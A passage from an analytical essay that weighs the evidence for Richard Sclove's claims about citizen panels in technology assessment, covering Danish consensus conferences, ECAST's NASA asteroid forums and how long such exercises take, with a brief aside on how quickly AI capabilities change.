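According to Sclove, several members of Congress have wondered whether lay panels would usurp Congress's authority or merely duplicate its public hearings. Vern Ehlers, a Republican congressman and physicist, raised these questions in 2009. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, had taken a similar view in 1995, just before Congress stopped funding the OTA.

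Sclove replies that panels only advise. Members of Congress talk to lobbyists every day without feeling that their power is at risk, and he finds it hard to see how listening to well-informed citizens could threaten it. He is right that panels have no legal power, but they could still exert political pressure. Lobbyists openly speak for clients, whereas a panel that claims to express informed public opinion could embarrass a legislator who votes the other way. Opinion polls already embarrass legislators in this way, but few people think polls usurp Congress's power.

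On duplication, Sclove points out that hearings mostly give a voice to experts and organized groups, whereas panelists belong to neither. He adds that panels might help Congress regain public trust. In a national survey by Indiana University, 77 percent of respondents gave Congress a D or an F for controlling the influence of special interests. This result is evidence that Congress has a problem with public trust, but it doesn't show that panels would help.

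Because nobody has to follow a panel's advice, officials can also ignore it. The more common objection is therefore that panels change nothing.

### Danish laws

Sclove's best examples of influence come from Denmark. He writes that conferences in the late 1980s influenced parliament to limit the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, and to ban the irradiation of all food except dry spices. Parliament also excluded genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research program. The Danish Board held conferences on gene technology in 1987 and on food irradiation and the human genome in 1989.

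These are specific decisions on subjects that panels had discussed, which makes them better evidence than a politician's praise. But the Board chose topics that parliament would soon have to deal with, so parliament might well have passed similar laws anyway. The Board was also subsidizing hundreds of local debates on biotechnology at the time. To separate a panel's effect from that of the wider debate, a researcher would need something like drafts of the bills from before and after the conference, or testimony from members who had changed their minds.

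Sclove instead cites interviews by the researcher Simon Joss, who found Danish members of parliament generally appreciative. Several eagerly pulled conference reports from their office shelves to show him, though the reports may not have changed any of their votes. Lars Klüver, the Board's director, told Sclove in 2009 that its participatory methods had become more influential than they were in the 1980s and 1990s. Klüver was hardly a neutral judge, and he was presumably thinking partly of methods other than consensus conferences, since the Board had not held one for four years.

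Sclove also calls the closing of the OTA "something of a natural experiment", because European countries continued to assess technology after Congress stopped. He says European assessment contributed to planning for climate change and to stricter regulation of chemicals. But Europe and the United States differ in many other ways, and European assessment included expert studies as well as lay panels. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what the panels achieved.

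### American panels and World Wide Views

Sclove acknowledges that American exercises before 2010 had little or no link to government decisions, because universities organized nearly all of them as research and demonstration projects. These included the 1997 telecommunications panel and the 2008 forum on human enhancement.

Officials made some use of the Boston panel's report on biomonitoring. California, the first state to set up a biomonitoring program, used it in workshops on the program's design, and a staff member at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention referred to it in public presentations. Sclove's sources include one of the conference's organizers, and he does not identify anything in California's program that the report changed. The evidence is thinner for a 2002 workshop on urban ecology that Sclove helped organize in Lowell, Massachusetts. The mayor and city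 planners said they were eager to use the results, but Sclove does not report whether they did.

The 2008 forum may have affected a 2009 Senate bill to renew the federal nanotechnology program, which required "deliberative public input in decision-making processes". The forum's organizers briefed Congress on the results, and all six of its sites had recommended more public deliberation. However, Sclove says only that the forum "may have influenced" the bill, and his source is Guston, one of the organizers. As Kaplan and colleagues note, the original 2003 law already called for public input, and the bill's drafters could have built on that without hearing of the forum. The provision also concerned how to consult the public, not how to regulate human enhancement.

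Sclove makes larger claims for World Wide Views on Global Warming. On September 26, 2009, about 4,000 people met at 44 sites in 38 countries, before the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen that December. They received the same information and voted on the same questions. Eighty-nine percent wanted developed countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25–40 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, a much deeper cut than most leaders had proposed.

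Sclove lists the attention that the results received. Ambassadors from five countries discussed them in the Danish parliament, organizers handed them to the president of Chile, and White House staff attended a briefing. The project's secretariat reported that ministers in eight countries were taking the results seriously. But Sclove was advising the secretariat, and he relied for much of this on emails its staff wrote in November 2009, before the summit began. The emails show that the organizers reached important people, but they cannot show that the results affected the negotiations, which ended without binding targets for the cuts that participants had asked for.

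ECAST's members seem to have drawn a similar lesson from the American part of the 2012 consultation on biodiversity, which used the same method. Kaplan and colleagues write that the experience taught them to involve policymakers in designing an exercise as well as in hearing its results. Mahmud Farooque, ECAST's principal coordinator, recalls that decision-makers liked the idea of public participation but that it did not fit easily into how agencies made decisions.

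### The NASA asteroid forums

ECAST's 2014 project for NASA is the best American test of whether the panels influence policy, because the agency had a decision to make and asked for the results in time to consider them. NASA planned to bring an asteroid, or part of one, into orbit around the moon, where astronauts could visit it. A robotic spacecraft would either capture an asteroid about 10 meters across (Option A) or pick up a boulder from the surface of an asteroid ten times as large (Option B). Farooque and Kessler (2023) report in *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* that NASA's leaders asked ECAST to move the forums up from December to November so that the results could inform this choice. In all, 186 people took part in Phoenix and Boston.

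The organizers evaluated the project themselves. Farooque and a member of the Loka Institute co-wrote the final report, *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015). Jason Kessler, who ran the NASA program that worked with ECAST, co-wrote a later journal article, *Integrating Public Deliberation into Engineering Systems* (Tomblin, Pirtle and colleagues, 2017).

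Kaplan and colleagues report that participants almost unanimously preferred Option B, which would also develop technology for voyages to Mars and help to defend the earth from asteroids. NASA chose that option. Kaplan and colleagues write that the agency included the participants' feedback in its decision process, but that the decision rested on many technical factors, and they describe the participants' preferences only as "consistent with" the decision. Elsewhere in the article they claim that NASA "directly integrated" the results into its decisions, which goes further than their evidence.

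NASA considered the participants' views and its choice matched them, but nobody has shown that it would have chosen differently without them. With only two options, an agency that ignored the forums would still have had an even chance of agreeing with them. NASA's chance was probably higher, because its experts had helped to prepare the forums and may have seen the same advantages in Option B.

An outside study, *Creatively interpreting policy to move science forward* (Torres and Fowler, 2022), examined how supporters inside NASA won acceptance for the forums, and deliberately set aside whether the forums affected the agency's decision. Torres and Fowler interviewed seven ECAST members and five NASA staff, whom they found mainly through ECAST's contacts. The supporters had persuaded colleagues in small meetings and presented the forums as an extension of existing policy. Other managers who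 had supervised the asteroid program might have known how much the results mattered, but they did not answer interview requests.

The forums may have had more effect on NASA's role in planetary defense. In 2014, many people at NASA thought the agency should only support the astronomers who watched for dangerous asteroids, but participants wanted it to lead the effort to stop them. NASA later set up an office for planetary defense. Kaplan and colleagues report that a NASA official said publicly in 2018 that the participants' views had influenced that decision. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says more cautiously that the forums seem to have helped. The official's statement is better evidence of influence than a match between the participants' preferences and NASA's, because it comes from inside the agency, but it was made several years after the event.

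Participants could not question the mission itself. When ECAST's social scientists drafted broad questions about it, NASA's program leaders took them as a challenge, and Kessler's team limited the discussion to how to capture an asteroid rather than why. Taming Complexity's blog post *Why NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission Failed* describes the forums as well run but "tacked on" to an existing process, with limited impact on the mission as a whole. NASA later abandoned the mission, so the chosen option was never carried out, even if participants had influenced the choice.

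### Getting officials to respond

ECAST's other projects suggest that results are most useful to officials who have asked for help with a decision. In Buffalo, New York, the regional transportation council hosted a forum on driverless cars and used the results in its strategic planning. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) paid for forums on climate resilience in eight cities but left local planners to decide whether to use the results, and Kaplan and colleagues admit that many did not.

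Official interest can also disappear, however good the forums are. ECAST lost its Department of Energy project because the administration changed after the 2016 election, and it then turned to foundations and local governments for money.

To make officials pay attention, Sclove proposed that a government body that commissions a panel should not make its decision just before the results arrive, and should respond to them formally. In Britain, some local authorities have accepted a contractual duty to respond to citizens' juries, which are similar to consensus conferences. Sclove also suggested involving decision-makers or their staff in the exercise. He warned that panels with no chance of affecting a decision could waste money and leave participants frustrated or angry.

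Officials with a duty to respond could still disagree with a panel, but they would have to explain why. Researchers would also have better evidence of a panel's influence, because they could compare each recommendation with the official reply. A looser version is a promise made in advance, and the Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a planned biobank in British Columbia, whose leaders promised to consider, in their policy discussions, suggestions from a public deliberation.

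ECAST has added a results-and-integration phase. Before finishing its analysis, it presents the first results to experts and stakeholders at a workshop and asks what else they would like to know. Many technical officials are not used to working with participants' written reasons and table conversations, so the workshop also lets them consider how to use such material. ECAST then briefs decision-makers and sends out reports. These steps make the results easier to use, but no one is obliged to use them.

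The phase was first tried in the project on solar radiation management, which was not tied to any particular decision. Kaplan and colleagues say this independence made the project more rigorous and legitimate, but they could not trace any effect on policy in a similar period. They see a general conflict, because working closely with an agency makes an exercise more likely to influence it but also makes the agency more likely to limit the questions, as NASA did.

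### How long an exercise takes

Critics who call panels too slow may mean that a panel takes too long, that its results arrive after the decision, or that it delays the technology.

Sclove says participatory exercises typically take 2 to 12 months, compared with about two years for an OTA study. A review of 18 OTA studies found an average of 26 months. Panels are quicker partly because they use existing research and do not send their reports out for long expert review. A panel on a subject nobody had studied would have to wait for experts to research it, so the comparison is less favorable to panels than it first appears. Sclove also concedes that building a network to run an exercise at several sites can take a year or more, though he expects later projects to go faster.

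ECAST's projects usually take between 18 months and three years, according to Kaplan and colleagues, although the public forum itself lasts only a day. Much of the time is spent analyzing what people said and running the focus groups, workshops and trials that ECAST introduced to make its framing fairer. Those additions have made it harder for ECAST to answer the objection that its panels are too slow.

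Participatory assessment can be done faster when necessary. The NASA and ECAST teams first met to plan the asteroid forums in May 2014 and held them six months later. Farooque says that ECAST would normally have had a year for the design alone. The results were useful because they arrived before NASA's decision, and a shorter exercise that missed the decision would have been less useful. Kaplan and colleagues therefore recommend timing forums to fit political opportunities rather than a grant's fixed schedule. Sclove's request that officials wait for the results would also help, but it would delay some decisions. It is reasonable to wait a few weeks for a report, but few agencies would agree to wait 18 months.

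Artificial intelligence is a hard case because its capabilities change so quickly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a skilled person would need. METR counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the length would grow about 1.5-fold during a two-month exercise, tenfold during a 12-month one, and between 32-fold and about a thousandfold over ECAST's usual 18 months to three years. A briefing on what AI can do would be badly out of date before the organizers published their report.

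Some questions stay relevant longer. For example, whether a company should have to explain an automated decision to the person it affects does not depend much on which model made the decision. The Stanford deliberation of October 2025 considered proposals of this kind. But organizers would still have to predict which questions will last, and ECAST's experience with driverless cars suggests that this is difficult. Finding and training hosts for those forums in four cities took almost a year. Kaplan and colleagues had expected the results to matter most to transportation planners, but by the end industry was more interested.

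Sclove hoped that the internet would shorten preparations. ECAST held its forums online during the COVID-19 pandemic and reached people in more places. But Kaplan and colleagues found that the online forums still needed many facilitators and note-takers and were not a good substitute for meeting in person. Reusing existing materials is a more promising way to save time. In the NOAA project, museum staff quickly learned to run forums with materials that ECAST had prepared centrally.

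### Would panels slow technology down?

An advisory panel cannot delay a technology by itself, but a government might delay one on the panel's advice. Sclove argues that early consultation can save time overall, because companies and governments learn what people object to before investing heavily and so avoid expensive disputes.

Sclove's main example is Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology company. The 1992 panel on genetically engineered animals accepted medical uses but deplored designing animals to suit industrial farming. Sclove writes that the company then re-evaluated its research strategy. He learned this from Klüver in a 1995 telephone call, and he does not say what the company changed or whether it saved any time or money. He also quotes a member of the Danish Council of Industry, who said that developers had been able to "forecast some of the negative reactions" and improve their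 products early. This evidence is more direct because it comes from industry, but it is one person's impression.

Sclove also cites a 1991 European Commission study, which found that more people in Denmark understood and supported their country's biotechnology policies than in other European countries. He connects this with the Board's conferences and debates. But Danes may have supported their policies because these were stricter, or because they already trusted their government more. To show that panels prevent disputes, a study would have to compare similar technologies, some with an early panel and some without.

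Sclove's own account of Europe also suggests that participation can slow some technologies. He credits European technology assessment, including the participatory kind, with helping countries move quickly on genetically engineered medicines but much more cautiously than the United States on genetically modified food. He considers the difference at least arguably constructive, but a farmer who wanted to plant the new crops would see it as the delay critics had warned about.
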